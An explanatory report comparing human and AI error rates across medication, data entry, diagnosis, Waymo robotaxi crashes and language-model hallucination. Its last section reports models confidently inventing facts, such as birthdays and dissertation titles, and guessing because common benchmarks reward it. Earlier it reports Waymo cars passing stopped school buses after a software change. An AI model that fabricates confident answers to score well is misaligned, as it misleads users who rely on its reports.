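At high dependence, the checker misses at least half the errors, however small N is. Training her to be more careful would therefore help little, but asking her to record the valve's position without seeing the checklist might help a lot. A different kind of safeguard, such as an alarm, can help more than either. If a closed valve sets off an alarm that the crew misses one time in 100, the valve stays closed in only about one job in 30,000, even with a highly dependent checker.

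The probabilities in the tables come partly from expert judgement. In *The Validation of Three Human Reliability Quantification Techniques*, Barry Kirwan and colleagues (1997) asked 30 assessors to use THERP or one of two similar methods to estimate error rates that other researchers had already measured. About 72 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the measured rate. That is accurate enough to show that people don't perform single actions with ten nines of reliability, but too rough to show whether a machine with a failure rate of one in 500 is better or worse than a person.

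### Measured rates in five occupations

Observers who follow hospital nurses on their rounds find more errors than one might expect from THERP's figures for single actions. Richard Keers and colleagues (2013) reviewed 91 such studies in *Prevalence and Nature of Medication Administration Errors in Health Care Settings*. In the median study, nurses and other staff made an error in 19.6 per cent of doses. Many of these errors were only in the timing, and without them the median was 8.0 per cent. Part of the difference is that giving a dose takes many actions. But at three errors in 1,000 actions, a dose would need about 28 independent actions to reach an error rate of 8 per cent, so interruptions and stress probably contribute too.

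Pharmacists do better. For *National Observational Study of Prescription Dispensing Accuracy and Safety in 50 Pharmacies* (2003), Elizabeth Flynn, Kenneth Barker and Brian Carnahan checked 4,481 prescriptions in American pharmacies and found errors in 77, or 1.7 per cent. They judged five of the errors clinically important, or about one in 900 prescriptions.

Data entry errors are counted per field on a form. Maryam Garza and colleagues (2023) pooled studies of medical research in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*. People who typed in data once got 0.29 per cent of fields wrong, almost exactly THERP's figure for skipping a step. When two people typed the same data and somebody resolved the differences, the rate was 0.14 per cent. If the typists' errors were independent, both would mistype the same field only about eight times in a million. The comparison is loose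 because the two rates come from different studies with different material, but it suggests that typists often make mistakes on the same fields, for example because of bad handwriting. People extracting information from medical records, which requires more judgement, got 6.57 per cent of fields wrong.

Estimates for diagnosis are less certain. David Newman-Toker and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department*, a systematic review for an American government agency, estimated that doctors misdiagnose patients in 5.7 per cent of emergency visits. They estimated that about 2.0 per cent of visits lead to harm from a misdiagnosis, and 0.3 per cent to death or serious permanent harm. By these estimates, about 19 in 20 misdiagnosed patients avoid death or serious permanent harm. The overall rates rest on three fairly small studies from Canada, Spain and Switzerland, and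 American emergency doctors objected to applying them to American hospitals.

Airline pilots have the largest known gap between errors and disasters. Trained observers have sat in the cockpit on thousands of normal flights and noted every mistake, however small. In *Defensive Flying for Pilots* (2006), Ashleigh Merritt and James Klinect reported that crews made at least one error on about 80 per cent of flights. About a quarter of the errors led to another error or put the aircraft in an undesirable state, such as the wrong altitude. On Vance's figures, about one flight in ten million ended in a fatal crash, so there were some eight million flights with errors for every fatal crash.

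### Doctors and Microsoft's diagnostic system

Microsoft compared its AI system MAI-DxO with physicians in a study published in *Science* in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians diagnosed 36 per cent with textbooks and online references, and 22 per cent without them. On more typical emergency cases the system scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent. The system failed about a quarter as often as physicians with references on the hard cases (17 per cent against 64) and less than half as often as physicians on the typical ones (20 per cent against 53).

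*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes how the test works. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, such as a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and bleeding around her tonsils, and can ask questions and order tests before committing to a single diagnosis. A language model with the full case file answers each question, revealing only what a clinician could learn from it. If the original doctors never ran a requested test, the model invents a result that fits the case, because replying "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. A second model marks the diagnosis out of five, and a four or five counts as correct because the treatment would be largely the same as for the correct diagnosis.

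Doctors reviewed 508 of the first model's answers and flagged eight as possibly inappropriate, but decided that none gave away the diagnosis. They also marked 112 of the diagnoses by hand and disagreed with the automatic marker on five, four of which they thought it had marked too strictly. So the test seems to be a sound measure of how well somebody solves written cases.

MAI-DxO checks its diagnoses by having one language model play a panel of five doctors, including one who looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and one who vetoes wasteful tests. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 model diagnosed 78.6 per cent of the cases correctly by itself and 85.5 per cent with the panel in its most accurate configuration, which also combined several runs. Together, the panel and the combined runs removed about a third of the failures. That is a useful gain, but much smaller than one would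 expect from five independent doctors, and it is consistent with the model making the same mistakes in each role.

The human scores are harder to interpret. The journal publishes these cases because they are puzzling, and a general physician would normally call in specialists, but Microsoft tested physicians working alone. Emergency doctors got 53 per cent of patients wrong in the simulation, but they seem unlikely to do so in practice, since Newman-Toker and colleagues estimate that 5.7 per cent of visits involve a misdiagnosis. Lapid (2026), in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, reports that the simulated cases came from a database of emergency admissions. People ill enough to be in such a database are probably harder to diagnose than the many visitors with sprains and minor infections. A doctor in a real department can also see the patient, ask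 a colleague, start treatment and change course if it doesn't work. The doctors' 47 per cent accuracy in the simulation is therefore a baseline for one doctor solving a written case alone. The AI system is clearly better by that measure, but a hospital can't infer from this result what would happen if the system replaced its staff.

In another *Science* study, from April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI model the real cases of emergency patients whom the hospital had already treated. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026) reports that the model matched and often outperformed doctors at several stages between arrival and admission. This makes it less likely that AI's advantage comes only from an artificial test. The researchers nevertheless said their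 results did not support replacing doctors. The AI's answers did not affect anybody's treatment in either study, so how often its errors would harm patients is still unknown. Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO in the same hospital, where it will assess patients in emergency waiting rooms, Lapid reports.

### How frequent errors lead to rare disasters

Vance's drivers fail once in ten billion decisions, and hospital staff get about one dose in twelve wrong. The rates differ because Vance counted deaths, which happen only after every chance to recover has gone, while the hospital observers counted all errors, whether or not they did any harm.

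The two kinds of figure are consistent if most errors get caught. Suppose drivers make 100 decisions per mile and get one in 1,000 wrong, which is about the rate THERP gives for simple actions. In 100 million miles they would make ten million mistakes, and only one would kill somebody. The driver corrects most mistakes within a second or two. Other drivers brake or swerve, wide lanes leave room for error, and seat belts and airbags save many of the people who do crash. Three independent layers of protection that each let through about one mistake in 200 would account for nearly all of the reduction from ten million mistakes to one fatal one.

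Such layers work only if there is time to use them and they don't all fail together. Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a dose. *Associations between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors* (Johanna Westbrook and colleagues, 2021), an observational study of nurses in an Australian children's hospital, found that only about one in 100 of the required checks was independent. In nearly all the others, the first nurse had told the second what to expect. Where double-checking was compulsory, it found no significant link between checking and fewer errors. THERP's formula for high dependence predicts this kind of weak effect.

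An AI system that takes over a person's job inherits some of these layers of protection, such as seat belts, which work equally well whoever is driving. Other layers depend on how people behave. A supervisor may know that a new clerk makes mistakes when tired or hurried, and so check more carefully at the end of a shift, but the time of day is no guide to when a language model will give a fluent wrong answer. Comparing a model's raw error rate with the number of people who die in accidents ignores these layers. A fair comparison uses the same kind of failure for both, such as wrong diagnoses per case or injuries per million miles.

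## Driverless cars and human drivers

Driving is one of the few jobs that people and AI systems do on the same streets, with public records of what goes wrong for both. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes how many miles they drive. Other operators publish little or no mileage data, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

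Even with Waymo's mileage, its crash records are hard to compare with those of human drivers. As IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains, until 2025 federal rules made operators of driverless cars report very minor incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. People generally have to report only crashes that injure somebody or cause more than about $1,000 of damage, and they often don't report those either. About half of all crashes, and a third of those with injuries, are never reported to the police.

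### Counting the same kind of crash

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, tried to solve this problem in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used the reports that operators filed between July 2021 and December 2024 with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 977 incidents. They were left with 736 after excluding those that happened off public roads, those in which a person was driving, and those that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car.

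For each crash, three researchers read the operator's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. If an airbag went off, the answer was yes. If somebody complained of pain but then left the scene, it was probably no. Two of the three had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved a Waymo with no driver.

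Over about 50 million miles without a driver, Waymo's cars had 1.28 police-reported crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas and years. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a margin of error from 60 to 75 per cent. Both crash rates exclude freeways because Waymo's driverless cars didn't use them at the time.

| City | Driverless Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
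|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The Austin result involves too few crashes to mean much. An average driver would have had 1.9 crashes over the same distance and Waymo had two, so one crash fewer would have put Waymo about 48 per cent below the human rate. The San Francisco figure may be unfair to Waymo, because the human rate covers the whole urban region, including Oakland, while Waymo kept roughly to the city. The mix of cities hardly affects the total. If the human rate is weighted by where Waymo drove, it falls to 3.84 and Waymo's advantage falls to 67 per cent.

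The researchers' judgement about which incidents people would report matters much more. If they had counted only the definite "yes" cases, Waymo would have had 25 crashes and a rate 88 per cent below the human one. If they had counted all 372 driverless incidents, its rate would have been 83 per cent above the human one. To check their coding, they looked for signs that the police had been involved, and found them in 68 per cent of the "yes" cases, 42 per cent of the "maybe" cases and 16 per cent of the "no" cases. At those rates, the police were involved in about 83 of the driverless Waymo incidents, which would make Waymo's rate about 59 per cent lower than the human one. Even this estimate probably overstates Waymo's rate, because police may take more interest in a driverless car than in an ordinary one.

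A driver can also be in a crash without causing it. The researchers judged that the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes, or one for every five million miles. Rear-end collisions between two vehicles give the clearest comparison, because one vehicle strikes and the other is struck. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front twice, a rate 91 per cent below that of human drivers, and were hit from behind 13 times. Waymo had no visible advantage in crashes with cyclists, but there were only three.

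### Waymo's figures and the objections to them

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers a longer period and focuses on injuries. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver. It calculates that they had 82 per cent fewer crashes with any reported injury than average human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or a death (three instead of 58). In Austin, where Waymo has driven 21 million miles, its rate of injury crashes is 84 per cent lower than human drivers'.

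Waymo builds its human benchmark from police records of crashes in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It then adjusts for where in each county its cars drive. Suppose people have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If Waymo drives three quarters of its miles downtown, its benchmark is five crashes per million miles. Waymo also raises the human figure for injury crashes, assuming that 32 per cent of them go unreported. Without this correction, its advantage on injuries would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries.

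These choices have a large effect in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo weights its benchmark towards crowded streets and adds unreported crashes, while the IIHS uses an average for a whole region without that adjustment. Waymo's cars still do 90 per cent better than human drivers by the company's method and 76 per cent better by the institute's. The agreement between such different benchmarks is reassuring, although the size of the advantage is uncertain.

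Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. Both comparisons depend on Waymo's own mileage counts and crash descriptions, and nearly all the descriptions the IIHS researchers read were partly blacked out. Waymo also pools data from years of different software versions, so the average could hide a bad release.

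Some of the fall in injuries must be because driverless taxis travel empty between customers, with nobody inside to get hurt. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 cars were empty. But this can't explain the fall in crashes. Waymo also points out that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle are down by 82 per cent.

Teoh and colleagues raise the possibility that robotaxis will add traffic, which would offset some of the benefit of a lower failure rate. At Waymo's claimed injury rate, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before the number of injury crashes rose. That seems unlikely, even with many empty trips.

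A more serious question is which humans to compare the cars with. The average includes people who are drunk, looking at their phones or driving aggressively. It is the right baseline for a city that wants to know what would happen if Waymos replaced ordinary traffic. A sober, attentive parent deciding whether to drive the children or send them in a Waymo needs to know how often sober, attentive people crash. Waymo uses such a driver as a standard in simulations, but nobody knows how many miles people drive sober and attentive, so their crash rate can't be calculated. Careful drivers would match Waymo's rate in the IIHS study only if careless and impaired driving accounted for about two thirds of human crashes. That is possible, and it would mean that Waymo's main advantage is avoiding impaired and distracted driving.

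The newness of Waymo's cars explains little of their advantage over human drivers. Waymo describes a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which bodily injury claims for its cars were 92 per cent lower than for all human drivers and 90 per cent lower than for people driving recent models.

### What is known about deaths

Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to show whether its cars reduce deaths. At the national rate of roughly one death per 100 million miles, about three deaths would be expected over Waymo's 271 million miles. The IIHS data allow a closer comparison. On the roads the institute studied, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than the national one partly because it counts a fatal crash between two cars once for each driver. At this rate, average drivers would have been in about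 six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance.

Waymo's count of three crashes with serious injuries or worse includes fatal crashes, so at most three were fatal, unless Waymo is missing a police report. At least two crashes in the period killed someone. In one, in January 2025, another car hit a driverless Waymo from behind at high speed while it was stopped at a red light in San Francisco. SegmentFault reports that the resulting six-car pile-up killed one person and injured five.

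In September 2025, an empty Waymo in Tempe, Arizona, was slowing to turn right and giving way to a pedestrian when a motorcycle hit its rear left corner and the rider fell into the road, according to the federal crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. A passing car then ran over and killed the motorcyclist and drove off, according to Boing Boing's *waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in tempe arizona* (2025). A third death occurred in Dallas in August 2026, after the period that Waymo's figures cover. Police told CBS News that a car struck a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (*Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026).

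On these accounts, none of the three deaths began with an error by a Waymo. They still belong in the comparison, because the human figures also include drivers who did nothing wrong. If Waymo's cars were as dangerous as average drivers and six fatal crashes were expected, there would be about a 6 per cent chance of two or fewer, and about a 15 per cent chance of three or fewer. If three were expected, the chance of two or fewer would be roughly even. The record is therefore encouraging, but it would not be very surprising even if the cars were no better than people at avoiding fatal crashes.

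Waymo also cites a simulation based on real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is a good sign, but the simulation can test only for the kinds of crash that people already have, and driverless cars may have others. In 2023 a car from Cruise, a rival company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise then took its cars off the road. Waymo's good record is no evidence of how other companies' cars perform.

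### The school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past buses showing these signals. The crash rates above do not include these incidents because none caused a collision.

Waymo explained the cause to the regulator in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already included a feature that kept cars from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, when a car had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes treated it as blocking the bus and moved it on. The feature and the change may each have worked acceptably alone, but together they made cars break the law to avoid blocking a bus.

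The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to five miles an hour and then drove past the stop arm. A video from Atlanta prompted NHTSA to open an investigation in October. Waymo's cars were then covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought earlier incidents were very likely. Waymo's engineers found the fault that month and installed a correction in every car between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations by then. At two million miles a week, the fleet had driven roughly 18 million miles with the fault.

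The school district in Austin recorded at least five violations after Waymo said it had issued an update, according to techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*, and reported another on 1 December. The district asked Waymo to stop operating when children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused and said it believed its fixes were sufficient, Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports. On 10 December, Waymo filed a formal recall covering all 3,067 vehicles with the software. The vehicles already had the correction, so none had to be brought in. By late January 2026, Austin had counted 23 violations, and Education Week (2026) reports that they had continued after the recall.

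One of these later cases had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo in Austin met an oncoming school bus and stopped correctly. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reports that three cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars in uncertain situations. A fourth car passed before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed.

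A Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after a human assistant gave it a wrong answer. The car had correctly detected a possible school bus, and it stopped and asked a human, as people often recommend for an uncertain AI system. The safeguard failed because the human was mistaken and the software gave that answer more weight than its own assessment. School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), goes too far, because the agency had not yet determined a probable cause.

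On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether Waymo's software fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents took place after Waymo said the fix was complete. The monthly rate may still have fallen, since the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix and the period afterwards was much longer. For example, if there were 40 incidents in those two months and 60 in the next six, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had halved. NHTSA has not published the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so outsiders can't compare the rates. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, though schools were closed for part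 of that time.

### People who pass the same buses

Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January had human drivers. School Bus Fleet reports that Austin's school district has recorded thousands of such violations in a school year, most of them by human drivers. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often people commit the same offence.

There are far more human drivers than Waymos, so the totals don't show who is worse, but a rough comparison per mile is possible. Waymo had driven at most 21 million miles in Austin when it had 23 recorded school-bus violations, which is at least one per million miles. People drive about 4.7 billion miles in half a year on the Austin area's ordinary roads, according to IIHS data. If "thousands" means 5,000 violations in half a school year, they also commit about one per million miles. The human rate is probably too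 low, because the area is larger than the school district, and the Waymo rate is certainly too low, because many of those 21 million miles came later. The estimate is too rough to show which rate is higher, but it doesn't suggest that Waymo's large advantage in crashes extends to school buses.

Human violations also differ from Waymo's in that each driver makes a separate mistake. In Westchester County, New York, fewer than 5 per cent of citations go to repeat offenders, according to School Bus Fleet. Waymo's violations in the autumn of 2025 were systematic because every car had the same fault. A video of one car in Atlanta was therefore evidence about cars in Austin, even those that had never encountered a school bus.

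One correction could also reach every car, and Waymo updated its whole fleet in 12 days. But a correction removes only the cause that the engineers have identified, and a car can pass a school bus for several reasons. The remote assistant's mistake in January, for example, was unrelated to the software's tendency to move out of the way.

### When many cars fail at once

A shared fault does the most harm when many cars meet the same conditions at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights over a large area, and Waymos stopped at junctions around the city and held up traffic. Waymo said that its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but that some first sent requests for confirmation to remote staff, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed.

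Suppose 1,000 cars each need 30 seconds of help once an hour. If the requests were spread evenly, they would keep about eight people busy. If they all came within five minutes, the company would need 100 people to answer them promptly. A company that staffed its centre for an average day wouldn't notice the shortage until such a surge happened. A thousand human drivers at dark junctions would also cause jams, and some would crash, but they wouldn't all depend on the same few people for help.

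Stopping is usually safe for a single car, but it became a nuisance during the power cut. It could be worse if stationary cars blocked fire engines or an evacuation. Other shared faults cause cars to keep moving when they should stop. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The number of crashes per million miles is a poor measure of this risk. It counts events one at a time, and a fleet could have an excellent record for years before one software release or one unusual day affected thousands of cars.

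### How much of the low rate comes from training

Waymo uses machine learning to recognise objects and predict what other road users will do, but training is only part of the system. Its cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, so a pedestrian the cameras miss in the dark may still show up on another sensor. The cars also use detailed maps that Waymo prepares in advance. They operate only in areas that Waymo has chosen, none of which has had much snow, and for most of their history they did not drive on freeways.

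Engineers test each new version in simulation and against set criteria before releasing it. A car can request remote assistance when its software is uncertain, and Waymo says this has helped it expand safely. The company also designs the software to keep to speed limits and requires passengers to wear seat belts. Several of these measures resemble the wide lanes, airbags and training that make human drivers safer than one would expect from their raw error rate.

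The published crash rates do not show how much each measure contributes, because they cover the whole system and Waymo does not run taxis without maps or lidar for comparison. Both benchmarks use human driving in roughly the same places, so choosing easy areas does not in itself make the comparison unfair. But it does keep the cars out of situations they may handle badly, and the IIHS researchers warn that their result may not hold in new locations.

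The school bus case gives some idea of how much software alone can affect a car's behaviour. The August release left the sensors and maps unchanged, but a change to prediction created a new kind of violation. In response, Waymo gave staying still for a school bus priority over keeping out of other vehicles' way. Better software can remove such faults but can also introduce them, so each improvement needs fresh testing. Even so, the August release had passed Waymo's tests before it went out.

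Better training can't eliminate another part of Waymo's crash rate, at least while people drive most of the other cars. Waymo's cars were or may have been the main contributor to ten of the 64 crashes in the IIHS sample, and eliminating all ten would lower its rate only from 1.28 to 1.08 per million miles. Better defensive driving might avoid some of the other 54, and Waymo's cars seem to get hit from behind less often than people's. But a car waiting at a red light with traffic around it can't avoid somebody who drives into it at high speed.

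## Language models that guess when they do not know

A language model that is unsure of a fact can say that it doesn't know, but it often makes something up. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for the birthday of one of the researchers, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in the autumn. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Meta's Llama also each invented a title for his doctoral dissertation.

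Researchers use the term "hallucinations" for plausible falsehoods like these. Models learn some of them from errors in their training text, but they would produce others even if that text contained no errors.

### Why predicting text leads to false statements

Developers first train a language model to predict text, and a good prediction doesn't have to be true. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard works well if it suggests "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna". But a model that uses the same skill to write whole sentences will make plausible but false claims about what people ate.

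The argument depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 per cent of the days for which she forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain. Training on prediction pushes a language model towards calibration, because correcting probabilities that are consistently too high or too low improves its predictions. A calibrated model produces each kind of statement about as often as that kind occurs in real text, including statements of facts that were missing from its training text.

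Alan Turing found a way to estimate how common such unseen facts are. Suppose a birdwatcher records 1,000 birds, and 200 of them belong to species she has recorded only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a species she has not yet recorded is about 200 in 1,000, or 20 per cent.

The same reasoning applies to birthdays. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. About 20 per cent of further statements from the same sources would then give birthdays that are not in the training text. If the model is calibrated, about 20 per cent of its own birthday statements must also give unseen birthdays. The model has no information about which of 365 dates is right for each person, so it will probably get at most one of 200 such statements right. About 20 per cent of its birthday statements will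 therefore be hallucinations.

The errors fall on birthdays the model never saw. It could memorise every birthday that it saw once and still have the same hallucination rate, because the one-off facts serve only to estimate how many others are missing. In general, Kalai and Vempala prove that

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small corrections

The corrections are small only when there is a lot of data. In the version of the theorem that Kalai and colleagues proved in 2025, the corrections for 1,000 birthdays would be too large for the result to be informative. With 100 million training examples, the corrections come to about two percentage points, so a calibrated model would have to hallucinate at least 18 per cent of the time.

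The 2023 proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others. *Innovation* (2026), a later analysis, notes that without the last assumption, the guarantee can disappear once the training text is large enough.

The theorem also covers only arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. It doesn't explain errors in sums, which follow rules, or errors about capital cities, which training text mentions many times. It also doesn't explain invented references to books and articles, which are among the best-known hallucinations. Authors and libraries list most publications in several places, so few should appear only once in training text. Kalai and Vempala suspect that models lack the capacity to store them all. If so, a larger model or access to a database of publications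 could fix the problem.

### Sorting true statements from false ones

The 2025 paper extends the argument to errors in general. Kalai and colleagues imagine an exam in which a model has to sort statements, half of them valid and half of them random errors. Any language model can take this exam because it gives every statement a probability. If there are E possible errors, the model accepts a statement with a probability above 1/E and rejects the rest. With V as the number of valid statements, they prove that

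error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − V/E − miscalibration

If the model wrongly accepts an error, it has given that error a fairly high probability and will sometimes write it. If it wrongly rejects a valid statement, it has given too little probability to something that real text contains. A calibrated model must then give the missing probability to other unlikely statements, nearly all of which are errors. The factor of two comes from the exam being half valid statements and half errors.

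The formula is easy to check for a birthday that the model has never seen. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. A model with no information gives every date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold. It therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and sorts half of the exam wrongly. By the formula, its error rate when writing is at least 2 × 50 per cent − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent. Somebody who picks a date at random is also wrong 99.7 per cent of the time.

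The link is useful because statisticians already know a lot about why sorting fails. Sometimes there is no pattern to learn, as with birthdays, and sometimes the model is badly suited to the pattern. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three in each of ten trials. Language models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step, spelled the word out and found the single D. Better training can therefore remove the counting error, but a model cannot work out a stranger's birthday by reasoning.

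### Tests that reward guessing

Neither theorem implies that a finished chatbot must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues note that a system would never hallucinate if it looked up answers in a database, did sums on a calculator and declined all other questions. It would say "I don't know" far more often than people do in ordinary text, so it would not be calibrated and the bounds would not apply to it. Alignment training already moves models away from calibration. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

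"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models still guess because developers compare them on tests that reward guessing. Of the ten popular tests it examines, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its marking guide "I don't know" could still score below a fairly good answer with invented details.

If a test gives one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, a model that is 20 per cent sure of an answer earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining. Guessing is better however unsure the model is, as it is for a student in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers.

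Now suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between zero and one. A model that is right with probability p scores on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The average score for answering is above zero only if the model's chance of being right, p, is greater than the threshold, t. With a threshold of 75 per cent, for example, a wrong answer loses three points (the 2025 paper misprints this as two). A model that is 60 per cent sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should decline.

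| Confidence in the answer | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 50%) | Penalty 3 (t = 75%) | Penalty 9 (t = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

Examiners have used such penalties for decades, including in earlier versions of the American SAT. The researchers propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess freely in a quiz and avoid guessing when errors are heavily penalised. They also want the best-known tests to do this, because a separate test for hallucination has little influence if every other test rewards guessing.

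Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their paper published in *Nature*. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so someone choosing by accuracy alone would pick o4-mini, the less trustworthy model.

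This shows that common tests reward guessing, but not how much of the guessing the tests cause, because developers also decide what to reward in training and can ignore leaderboards. If developers have that much choice, models of similar ability should differ widely in how often they guess.

### How often current models guess

Language models differ widely on AA-Omniscience, a test of about 6,000 factual questions from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis (2025) defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and refusals.

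In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put this rate at 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best public model. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave October figures of 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

The first figure means that when GPT-6.2 Astra did not answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59 per cent of the time and declined to answer the rest. Only Claude Fable 5.2 answers more of the questions correctly. Artificial Analysis gives this as a ranking without a percentage, but suppose GPT-6.2 Astra gets 65 out of 100 questions right. It would then answer about 21 of the other 35 wrongly and decline 14, so about one in four of the answers it gave would be wrong.

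The hallucination rate is of little use by itself, as accuracy figures for some other models show. According to *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39 per cent of questions correctly but had hallucination rates of 64 and 81 per cent respectively. Claude Fable 5.1, a more recent model, answered 67 per cent correctly and had a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 43, according to Artificial Analysis's results page. This implies that it answered 24 per cent of questions wrongly and that the remaining 9 per cent counted as neither right nor wrong.

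| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64% |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | about 73% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had a higher hallucination rate than Grok 4 but gave far fewer wrong answers, because it answered more questions correctly. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on the same results page, at 1 per cent. It rarely guesses wrongly, but a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

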